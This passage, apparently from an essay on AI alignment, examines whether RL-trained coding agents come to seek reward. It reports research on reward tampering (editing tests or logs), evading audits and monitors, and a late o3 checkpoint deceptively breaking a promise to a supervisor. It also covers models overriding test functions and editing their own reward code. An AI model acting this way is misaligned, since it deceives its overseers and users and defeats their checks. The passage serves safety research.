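Cotra discusses this reply in the *Appendices*. People find elaborate lies tiring, and a model might too. She accepts that this could be enough to make a model honest if honesty earned almost as much reward as the training game, though she is far from certain. But she expects the difference in reward to be large, because people have large blind spots, and she notes that people often lie when the stakes are high.

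Cotra also considers whether a model might learn an aversion to cheating while it is still too weak to get away with it, and keep that aversion later. Similarly, most adults who learned as children not to steal don't spend their lives looking for safe chances to do it. She is unconvinced because a language model reads about reward early on, so it never has an innocent stage like a child's. She also doubts that the aversion would survive if deception were consistently rewarded.

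The same early reading can support the opposite conclusion. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists reasons why the intended motives might start with an advantage. Developers describe them to the model at length, and the model has learned from human writing, in which people often care about doing a job properly. Mallen also observes that many current models probably never learn some hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them during reinforcement learning and training cannot strengthen an action that never occurs. Cotra's argument is about the policy that earns the most reward, and real training often stops well short of that policy.

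*Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a toy model to explore when reasoning about reward would come to dominate an agent's choices. As in the earlier calculation, the agent mixes two ways of choosing, here with and without reasoning about reward. In this model, however, both improve with practice, and practice on one task can help with others. If reasoning about reward earns more reward at first and carries over to new tasks better than other skills do, it becomes dominant once there are enough different tasks. The rarer it was at the start, the more tasks this takes. On a single task, the other skills can become dominant if the agent learns them quickly enough.

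This supports Cotra's worry that varied, tricky episodes could backfire, but the essay warns against taking the model's details too seriously. The model also has one category for everything other than reasoning about reward, including habits that apply just as widely, such as doing what the designers want. A reader made a similar point about arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere and is unrelated to seeking reward.

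The inspection example suggests that simplicity helps designers most when they have already made audits hard to predict. If every episode has the same 30% chance of an audit, judging whether anyone will look adds no reward, so an agent that just does the work is simpler and no worse off. If the agent can predict audits, that judgment adds 0.2 of reward per episode, which may justify the effort.

### Audits that nobody can predict

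A uniform audit rate can also produce more honest work with fewer audits. In the example, any rate above 20% gives honest work the higher expected reward if the agent cannot tell the episodes apart. The designers could therefore audit a smaller share of patches than the divided scheme's average of 30% and get honest work in all episodes instead of a third of them.

Cotra grants much of this in the *Appendices*. A model that is unsure whether an opportunity is a trap will probably pass up some that it could have taken safely. The uncertainty makes the model behave better without making it care about the outcome, and for many purposes good behaviour is what the designers want.

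Larger penalties can partly replace more frequent audits. If the penalty for a detected shortcut were 8 instead of 1, the shortcut would not be worth taking even at a 5% audit rate. But the same penalty would apply to honest work that an auditor flagged by mistake.

Designers might also run audits with fewer resources by using copies of the agent as auditors. Mallen argues in the essay for Redwood Research that a reward-seeker would probably report another copy's misconduct, since it seeks its own reward and gains nothing from the other's. This works only while the developers can recognise good reports and reward them. Once the misconduct is too subtle for them to identify even when they look carefully, the auditor no longer expects a reward for reporting it.

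Auditing patches at random doesn't help with a fault that the engineer would miss in every patch. It also leaves open how the agent will behave after training, when it may conclude that its reward no longer depends on anyone's verdict. Mallen distinguishes agents that always act on the possibility that they are still in training, however strong the evidence against it, from agents that give reward less weight as they become confident that training is over. The first kind would keep behaving as if audits were possible, while the second would fall back on its other motives, which could be better or worse. Training may favor the first kind, because an agent that wrongly thinks its training has ended might slack off and lose reward. But Mallen notes that this pressure may be weak if, during training, the agent is never as sure that training is over as it will be in actual use.

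### Favouring the honest solution directly

When two solutions earn the same score, designers can still try to favour one by adding a regularizer, a term in the training objective that penalises some property of the solution other than its errors. Christiano and colleagues examine several regularizers that might favour the direct translator.

One approach is to penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours. But if the predictor is large and its concepts are very unlike ours, that mapping could become more complicated than the model of a person.

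The researchers find a penalty on computation more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator must compute what a person would conclude. This fails if the human reasoning needed in training is fairly easy, because simulating it then takes the same amount of computation however large the predictor grows. The researchers think a clever choice of training questions might still let the translator use less computation than the simulator, but they leave this open.

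Another suggestion is to compare answers across cases. If two plans are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions the tampering only there is probably simulating a person. A reporter could in principle learn to pass these comparisons too, but that might be harder than answering honestly.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to propose solutions. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32 that overcame every counterexample it had listed. ARC then described a new counterexample to each of the main approaches. One prizewinning idea used a series of thefts in which a robber raises a false picture in front of the camera, faster each time, until the movement falls between two frames. A direct translator would describe the last two thefts in almost the same way, while a human simulator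 would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe", so the designers could penalise sudden switches. But the predictor may store its knowledge in a form where a tiny change reverses the meaning, as adding "not" does to a sentence. The direct translator's answers would then switch suddenly too.

These results are more discouraging for someone who wants a guarantee, as ARC did, than for someone who wants better odds. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and he and his colleagues regarded several of the failed ideas as useful parts of a practical attempt.

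Comparing cases seems the easiest of these ideas to apply to a coding agent. In the inspection example, a pure reward-seeker switches from the shortcut to honest work when its estimate of the audit rate rises above 20%. An agent that cares enough about the function does not switch, so designers could look for the switch in pairs of tasks that differ only in how likely an audit seems. A penalty on computation is harder to apply. It would discourage long reasoning about who will check the patch, but also the reasoning that a real fix requires, and looking up stored answers takes less computation than either.

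## How an agent's own actions can bring reward and outcome back into line

One condition for removing a spurious feature is that the training examples do not depend on what the learner does. An image classifier meets this condition because its answers cannot alter the photographs. A coding agent in reinforcement learning does not meet it, because it learns from on-policy data, which its own actions produce. Its choices determine which patches the engineer sees and can sometimes affect how she judges them.

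Designers who have separated the tests from the outcome may therefore find later that the two agree again. The agent may have stopped writing patches that pass the tests without working. It may still write them, but only where nobody checks, or it may have interfered with the checking. The designers' records can look the same in all three cases, even though the date function works reliably only if the agent has stopped.

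### When shortcuts become rare

Suppose the agent can write either an honest fix or a shortcut. Both pass the visible tests, but the engineer reads every patch, so the honest fix gets a reward of 1 and the shortcut gets 0. If the agent writes the shortcut with probability p, the test result doesn't match the outcome in a fraction p of episodes, and the expected reward is 1 − p.

If an adjustable number z sets p, as in the earlier calculation, the slope of the expected reward is

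dJ/dz = −p(1 − p).

The minus sign means that training makes shortcuts rarer, but the push against them weakens from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01. It weakens because the agent rarely writes anything for the engineer to reject, even though the audits are as accurate as before.

Progress therefore slows as shortcuts become rarer. If it takes 1,000 small updates to bring shortcuts from 50% to 10%, it takes about 8,000 in total to reach 1% and about 76,000 to reach 0.1%.

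Real training also has to estimate the slope from a limited batch of episodes. At p = 0.01, about 53% of batches of 64 episodes contain no shortcut. Every patch in such a batch earns the same reward, so an algorithm that compares each reward with the batch average learns nothing from it. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that when a model's reward on an input varies little, the expected gradient for that input is close to zero, whether the reward is high or low. An agent that writes the shortcut 99% of the time therefore gets the same small expected gradient as one that writes it 1% of the time, although the first agent loses the reward in nearly every episode.

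Many algorithms partly compensate by using the advantage, which is the reward minus the reward the agent could expect on average. In this example, the advantage is −(1 − p) for a shortcut and p for an honest fix, so a shortcut that has become rare counts heavily when it occurs. Suau (2025) found in *Breaking Habits* that, in three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped much better when something forced them off their usual path. Using the advantage reduces the harm from small samples but leaves the expected slope unchanged, and the agent still has to write a shortcut before training can discourage it.

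### Why a fixed set of examples is different

One could object that the same thing happens in supervised learning, because an example that a classifier has already learned also stops changing it much. If the classifier gives the wrong answer with probability p, the usual loss is −log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to z is p. The table compares this with the coding agent.

| Chance of the wrong choice | Push from a fixed labelled example | Push from on-policy reward |
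|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The objection is right about learners that are already doing well, since the two cases hardly differ in the bottom rows, but they do differ in the top row. A labelled photograph of a cow on sand corrects a classifier most strongly when the classifier is most wrong, because the photograph stays in the set whatever the classifier predicts. The coding agent, by contrast, can learn that the honest fix earns more only if it occasionally tries it.

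The agent also stops reaching some situations entirely. If it learns not to open the test file, for example, it produces no more episodes in which it has read the stored answers, so training no longer checks what it would do with them. If a user later pastes the tests into a request, the agent faces a choice that its recent training has not covered.

### Correlations that the agent creates

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, showed how an agent's own behaviour can introduce a misleading correlation. Their agent starts at one end of a maze, where it sees a green or purple signal, and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the other end. At first it has to remember the signal. Once it always takes the upper path for one colour and the lower path for the other, it can choose the goal from its location alone and forget the signal.

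The researchers then tested the agent in a maze with a patch of ice that pushed it from one path to the other. Performance in the icy maze improved early in training, then fell as the agent settled into its routine. They call the cause policy confounding. The agent's own consistency had made location a reliable guide to colour, whereas in CoinRun the game always put the coin at the right-hand end.

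Something similar could happen to the coding agent. When it writes shortcuts half the time, only half of the patches that pass the tests work, but once it writes them only 1% of the time, 99% of those patches work, and passing the tests again predicts the engineer's approval very well. If part of the agent estimates how much reward a patch will earn, that part can go back to relying on the tests with almost no loss of accuracy. This can happen even though the designers have not changed their episodes, because the agent now writes few patches that pass the tests but don't work.

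The mazes are small, and Suau and colleagues do not claim to know how common policy confounding is in realistic settings. They think the risk arises mainly after an agent has settled on one way of acting, because its data remain varied until then.

### Agreement that exists only in the records

An agent can also write real fixes when it thinks it is being evaluated and shortcuts the rest of the time, as in the inspection example. Suppose it writes shortcuts in 1% of the episodes that the engineer audits and in 60% of the others. She finds that 99% of the patches that pass the tests also work. In the unaudited episodes only 40% do, but nobody records whether the function works in those episodes.

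Training does little to correct this. The corrective push is only 0.01 in the audited episodes, where few shortcuts remain, and zero in the others, because there both patches pass the tests and earn a reward of 1.

The engineer's records can then make the problem worse. The designers might conclude from them that audits are no longer worth her time, or train a simple screening program on the patches she has audited to choose which ones she reads in future. Nearly all the audited patches that passed the tests also worked, so the program would learn to predict that a patch works if it passes the tests.

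### Interfering with the score

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies reward tampering, in which an agent influences the process that produces its reward, and distinguishes it from exploiting a badly designed reward. A lookup patch is not tampering, because it exploits gaps in the tests without changing them.

Tampering can change the scoring rule or the information the rule receives. A coding agent could change the rule by editing the tests so that every patch passes, or change the information by deleting failed runs from the log that the engineer reads before deciding.

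The researchers analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark the agent's decisions and its reward. A simple version for the coding agent contains three paths:

- agent's edits → function → reward
- agent's edits → tests → reward
- agent's edits → log → engineer's decision → reward

The designers want the agent to earn its reward through the function. An agent that maximises reward has a reason to influence something else, such as the log, only if it can and doing so would increase its reward. The designers can rule out that reason if no path runs from the agent's edits through the log to the reward. Such a path doesn't establish that the reason exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. The diagrams also don't show whether training will produce an agent that maximises reward, which Turner disputes.

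One of their examples is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. Two switches determine whether diamonds and rocks earn or lose points, and the agent can flip a switch by standing on it. The initial setting wrongly rewards rocks, but it changes to the correct one if the agent walks past the user. The agent earns the most reward by making both objects worth a point and then collecting both. In another version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera, so that the goal area always appears full of them.

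Suppose the designers build an episode in which a shortcut passes the tests but the engineer should reject it. If the agent edits the log and she approves the patch, the tests, the audit and the reward all indicate success, although the function is still broken. The data no longer contain the contrast that the designers intended. Training then makes editing the log more likely, and more episodes of the same kind give the agent more practice at it.

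### Choosing which standard applies

If the agent's actions affect whether an audit happens, the agent can partly choose whether it must satisfy the engineer or only the tests. For example, if short patches escape review, it can split a large shortcut into several short patches.

In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues study agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. They compare such an agent to a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child can determine the advice by choosing which parent to ask.

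A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's experience does no more than provide evidence about those facts. If F is a possible reward function, w a way the world might be, and h everything the agent has done and seen, this means

P(F | h) = Σ_w P(F | w) · P(w | h).

The child's process meets this definition if the parents always agree, because it then makes no difference which of them the child asks. A weaker property, which the researchers call being unriggable, requires only that the agent cannot change the average of the reward functions it might learn. That isn't always enough. For example, a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss might be able to arrange beforehand to be rewarded when its opponent wins. The reward would still have a 50% chance of favouring white, so the weaker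 property would hold. But the program would choose this arrangement, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

The researchers also trained an agent on a grid version of the career problem. In one case both parents would say "doctor", and the agent had learned this. Under its instructions, the two careers counted as equally likely to be right as long as it asked neither parent. So it avoided asking and went straight for the money, which scored 4.9 points under that uncertain standard. Under the standard it would have had to adopt after asking, the same behavior lost 0.1 points, when it could have gained 0.9. An agent that steers its patches away from review is similarly avoiding information that would change how its actions are scored.

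One remedy is to use a standard that the agent's actions cannot have affected. Suppose an agent's designers will write down a reward function in an hour. If the agent is told to maximise whatever they write, it has a reason to influence them or to write the function itself. Telling it instead to maximise the function they would have written if they had never switched it on removes that reason, because nothing it does now can change what that function would have been.

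### Learners that shape their own data

These problems also arise outside reinforcement learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) considers programs whose predictions change what they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The data follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on the program's parameters θ. In ordinary supervised learning, such as training a classifier on a fixed set of photographs, D is the same for every θ.

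A performatively stable model is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. It can differ from a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest possible error once its influence on the data is taken into account.

The researchers illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose, for example, that heads would come up 70% of the time if nobody made a forecast, and that each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. A program that forecasts 70% will see heads 74% of the time. Repeated retraining leads it to forecast 75%, and heads then come up exactly 75% of the time. Yet a forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error than 75% does. This forecast is too high, since heads then come up only about 77% of the time, but its error is lower because it makes the coin more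 predictable.

Forecasts can therefore match results partly because the forecaster influenced those results. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from those outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining settles on the worst possible model. Most methods in this field still aim first to find a stable model, according to the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026). The designers' screening program could be stable in this way. If it sends the engineer only patches from episodes where the agent behaves well, each round of retraining will confirm that the tests are trustworthy.

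*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner will exploit its influence on its data. A news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers' clicks better, or by changing its readers so that they are easier to predict. The paper defines an incentive as present if the behaviour would improve performance, and as hidden if the learner would not learn the behaviour even with ample training. A learner that behaves well may therefore still have an incentive to do otherwise, and a change in the training method can expose it.

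The researchers tested this with an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect, and with a standard algorithm it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and replaces the worst with copies of the best. Many agents then cooperated, giving up immediate reward to improve their own future circumstances.

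Another algorithm, Q-learning, went wrong without any such competition. It estimates the value of each action from the agent's experience. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its experience was mostly of cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which loses half a point. This experience made cooperation look about as good as defection, so in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

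### When agreement is welcome

Designers often want a system to change its own data. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a program that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, the drivers brake and the collisions it predicted do not happen. The coding agent likewise changes its own data if it has stopped writing shortcuts in every kind of episode. Tests and outcome then agree because the functions work, and the weak training signal results from the agent's success.

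Agreement between reward and outcome is welcome if the agent produces it by changing the function, but not if it does so by influencing the tests, the log or which patches the engineer reads. Designers can't distinguish these cases by comparing the reward with records that the agent may have influenced, so they need some evidence about the function that doesn't depend on those records.

Even real agreement between reward and outcome may not last. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on imperfect substitutes for a true reward in a range of small artificial environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agents pursued the substitute harder. How well the two rewards agree depends on what the agent is doing, so good agreement at one stage of training is only limited evidence that they will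 agree later.

### Keeping the contrast in the data

The simplest remedy is a fixed dataset. The designers can save old shortcuts together with the engineer's decisions and keep training on them after the agent stops producing new ones. The agent cannot influence those decisions because the engineer has already made them. In the icy maze, an algorithm that learned from its last 100,000 experiences still performed well long after it had settled on a route. When it kept only the last 10,000, its performance fell because nearly all of them came from the same routine.

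However, a stored set contains only shortcuts that the agent has already tried or the designers have thought of, and a more capable agent may find others. Krueger and colleagues also warn that training on previously collected data can be a brittle way to hide an incentive, because designers may not realise that a later change to the learning algorithm will expose it.

Designers can also force the agent to take actions it would now avoid. Suppose they replace its choice with a shortcut in 5% of episodes and train on the result as if the agent had chosen it. If the algorithm compares rewards with their average, the push has strength b(1 − b), where b is the share of episodes that now contain a shortcut. At p = 0.01 that is about 0.056 instead of 0.01, and it never falls below about 0.048, however rare the agent's own shortcuts become. If the designers instead reweight the forced episodes to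 reflect how often the agent would have written a shortcut itself, the expected push returns to p(1 − p).

Suau and colleagues tried a cruder version, replacing 20% of an agent's moves with random ones. This kept its performance from declining in the icy maze, but was not enough in a maze where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door. Too much randomness can also change which behaviour is best, and random actions may be unsafe outside a simulator. For a coding agent, random edits would rarely add up to a plausible shortcut, so the designers would have to write the shortcuts themselves and, as with a fixed dataset, could include only the ones they thought of.

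Neither method helps much if the agent can interfere with new scores. In that case, the designers need measurements it cannot affect. They might run the tests on a separate machine, keep a log that the agent cannot edit, and decide at random before each episode whether the engineer will read the patch. The random choice also prevents the agent from avoiding review by splitting up its work. But Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

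They prefer to remove the agent's reason to tamper. One of their proposals is an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function and plans as if that function will never change. It gains nothing by making its future scoring more generous, and it has no reason to resist a correction. In the grid with the switches, such an agent leaves the switches alone, does not avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds. They leave it to later work to turn this principle into a practical training method. The method would not repair a reward function that was wrong from the start, such as one based on a test suite that accepts broken patches.

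Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of an environment, so that none of them stayed long enough to benefit from its own changes. This largely worked in their simple tests but failed in a simulated news service.

Armstrong and colleagues' proposed standards are even harder to set up. The designers must specify in advance what counts as evidence about their wishes, including what it means to ask someone. If people can modify a process while it is running, the agent can almost certainly steer it. Designers who want to be able to correct a faulty test suite halfway through training must therefore leave the agent some chance to influence the correction.

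## What experiments with trained models show

A reward-seeker and an outcome-seeker can both write good patches, so Højmark and colleagues test how a model reacts to new beliefs about its grader. If the model comes to believe that the grader likes a certain style of code and users dislike it, only a reward-seeker has a reason to adopt that style. The experiment gives fairly direct evidence about what a trained model aims at, whereas most studies of reward hacking measure only how often a model cheats.

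### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In Python, a one-line "list comprehension" and a longer for-loop can build the same list, so the choice between them is a matter of style. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks.

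The grader gap, as Højmark and colleagues define it, is

(rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't).

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users' preference would have a negative gap.

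A simpler experiment would give the model a single belief, such as that the grader rewards comprehensions. If the model then wrote more of them, it might be seeking reward, but it might also have inferred that users want whatever graders reward. The researchers call this belief transfer, and it spoiled their early attempts. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then had it read documents about an EU law requiring comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test could not show which party it was trying to please. Giving the two parties opposite preferences avoids this problem, because the model cannot then serve one by obeying the other.

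The researchers trained each copy of the model on about 9,200 documents that describe what each party wants. The documents never describe how an AI system responded, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be quicker, but a capable model may then suspect a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to users.

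When averaging over several tasks, the researchers measure the gap in log-odds, where a rate r becomes log(r/(1 − r)). This corrects for rates that have little room to move. For example, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 90% to 96% are both increases of about 1 in log-odds.

### Four stages of an o3 training run

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from different points in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Besides the grader, the documents described what users and OpenAI's leadership wanted and what the invented EU law required. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow it. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of parties and two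 directions.

On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python exercises and on a test about keeping promises. It was smaller, and uncertain in some pairings, on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

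The researchers separately examined whether the grader gap rose because later checkpoints remembered the documents better. They found that neither this nor other explanations, such as longer reasoning, adequately accounted for the rise. The flat results for the other pairs do not rule out better recall. If a model always follows the grader when it recalls the documents, and its recall rises from 20% of attempts to 60%, its grader gap would triple without any change in what it aims at. The gap between two parties that it treats equally would stay at zero.

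These results concern the model's aims, because nothing about the tasks favours one style of quotation mark over the other. But following the grader's preferred style does users very little harm, so the researchers ran a second set of tests in which following the grader meant lying.

### A promise to a supervisor

In one of these tests, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but a supervisor will grant it the permissions it needs only if it promises never to use that tool. The model can therefore finish the task only by breaking its promise. The researchers trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy to believe the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

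| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The gap was small early in training and large late in training.

In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considers whether this is a test of honesty and concludes that the grader only runs unit tests. The checkpoint makes the promise while planning to break it, and its reasoning describes the plan as deception.

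The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it was given any documents. Being taught that the grader rewards finished tasks hardly changed its behaviour, so the gap comes almost entirely from the other copy becoming much more honest. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before, whichever belief it was taught. The researchers suspect that documents about honesty made both copies consider honesty more often.

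The copy that improved is the most relevant to decorrelated episodes. Training on the documents didn't reward it for keeping promises, and the researchers intended the documents to change only its beliefs about what other parties want. Yet it broke its promise only 9% of the time. Designers who saw the same fall after penalising broken promises might easily have concluded that they had made the model honest. The experiment shows that a change in belief can improve a model's behaviour this much, but not how often ordinary training works that way.

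### Models whose aims the researchers knew

To check the method on models with known aims, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. One was trained to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right party for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap in favor of the grader over users.

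On the other three coding tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new aim less thoroughly than the other two. It did shift towards users compared with the original model, so the method seems better at detecting changes in a model than at establishing which party the model puts first.

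Two models from Redwood Research gave a more independent check. Redwood had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with unit tests as the grader, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured the average grader gap for list comprehensions on short exercises:

| Model | Before hacking training | After hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
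| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures fit Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more deeply. The pattern also held on most of the other coding tests, but not for Kimi K2.5 on the promise test, where the estimates were very uncertain.

The rise in gpt-oss-120b is evidence against the idea that hacking agents learn only narrow habits. The invented documents never mention editing test files, and an agent that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to write more comprehensions after reading that a grader favors them. This model seems to have learned something closer to finding out what the grader favors and doing it. However, its training rewarded hacking, so the result doesn't show what a model learns when an audit rejects the hacks.

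### What the grader gap cannot show

The gap measures how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader. It doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The method also doesn't cover every party whose wishes a model might follow. For example, OpenAI's published rules for its models might influence o3 more than the grader does.

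A small gap, or none, is also hard to interpret, because the model might not be a reward-seeker or the documents might not have worked. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the beliefs reliably affected behaviour. In more complicated tasks, models often failed to use what they had learned from the documents, even when they could state it when asked directly. More capable models may also notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs, although the researchers found no clear sign of this in their experiments.

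The main trend comes from a single training run, and the tests are mostly short. The documents might accidentally favour one party, for instance by describing it more believably. That could distort the size of a gap but not its growth, since every checkpoint was given the same documents. Random variation between training runs looks small. Five repeats of one setting, using an earlier version of the recipe, gave results within 4 to 6 points of one another. But the repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, so entirely new documents would probably have produced more variation.

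### Penalising a known shortcut

A second kind of experiment trains directly against cases where the grader is wrong. One open-source benchmark does this with a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model solves programming problems, and the function run_tests() scores its answers. A deliberate flaw in the setup lets the model replace this function by including its own run_tests() in its answer. The prompt names the function but doesn't mention the flaw.

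Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it found the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, 79% of its answers passed only its own tests, and another 14% were correct but replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers then added a monitor that checked each answer during training. In the penalty condition, a flagged answer lost as many points as a correct answer gained. In the screening condition, the training algorithm ignored flagged answers. The table gives the average rate of hacking after training.

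| Training | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 79% |
| Penalty, perfectly accurate monitor | about 0% |
| Screening, perfectly accurate monitor | 0.9% |
| Penalty, monitor right 90% of the time | 15% |

These penalties succeeded in getting honest code from this model. With a perfect monitor, the models also solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw. The penalties are very close to the original proposal, with the monitor serving as the audit.

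The 15% is an average over three runs, one of which learned to hack. The scoring explains how that could happen. A correct answer earned 3.5 points and a wrong one usually earned 0.5 for using the right format. A hack earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if not, so with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, it was worth on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

Hacking therefore earned less reward than solving the problem but more than failing honestly, and many of the problems were hard for such a small model. Both the size of the penalty and the accuracy of the monitor matter.

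Penalties based on a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, reduced hacking to 0% even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. The researchers think the probe may have picked up early signs of a hack, but they did not establish this.

Some runs also suggest how an agent can escape an imperfect audit. In runs where hacking took hold despite a probe or a judge (another language model that reads each answer), the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. The judge was worse at assessing long answers, and in one run the answers grew much longer. There were too few such runs to prove that the model was learning to evade the monitor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) treats such a monitor as one more imperfect part of the reward that the model learns to maximise.

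The benchmark measures only behaviour. The final evaluation used a new name for the test function, so the models had not just memorised a name, but the flaw was the same as in training. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. People who expect decorrelated episodes to work like swapped photographs would predict success with a small model, one obvious shortcut and an accurate check, and so would people who doubt it.

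### Training on honest answers alone

In the Qwen experiments, screening removed every successful hack, but correct answers that replaced the test function could still pass. Replacing the test function persisted and became more common, and a small amount of hacking returned with it.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) produced a similar effect on purpose in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with tests, one of which was wrong. As with the planted error in the date function, an honest solution would fail that test and only a special case would pass it. They also told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones and checked them by hand, which left 146. Then they deleted the instruction to pass the tests and trained the model on these answers.

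The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. It cheated less when the researchers trained it on the same answers but left the instruction in place.

The reasoning before each answer probably explains this result. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. In some, it considered adding a special case for the wrong test and then decided against it. Training on these passages without the instruction that had prompted them taught the model to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to. This effect seems to have outweighed that of the 146 examples of the right decision.

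Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from a closely related model's output even though the text doesn't express it. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. Deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it in every model. Since subliminal learning should be weak between different models, it cannot be the whole explanation. Readers suggested a more decisive test, training on the answers without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that it would be valuable.

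Turner suggested the idea for the experiment, and its result supports his view that reward strengthens whatever thinking came before a good outcome. One reader pointed out that the experiment tests a narrower claim, that training on written reasoning makes a model write similar reasoning more often. The hidden computation behind an answer could still change in some other way.

For decorrelated episodes, the danger is that a model works out that a test is wrong, thinks about what will earn the reward, and then writes the real fix. The fix passes the audit, and training strengthens everything that led to it, including the thinking about reward. The experiment shows that perfectly accurate labels on the final answers aren't always enough to prevent reward hacking. It used a small set of fixed examples, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens in reinforcement learning, and the researchers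 say its mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

Azarbal and others have since used this effect in reverse, in a method they call recontextualization. They generate answers from the model with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model on those answers with a more permissive prompt in its place. They aim to make the good behaviour carry over to situations that would allow worse behaviour.

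### From flattery to tampering

Two experiments from 2024 had already tested whether correcting a model's behavior in one setting also changes it in others. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. In an early task, it could flatter users by agreeing with their politics, and in a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. In a final task withheld from training, the model could edit the code that calculated its own reward, and it did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14%). A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 attempts.

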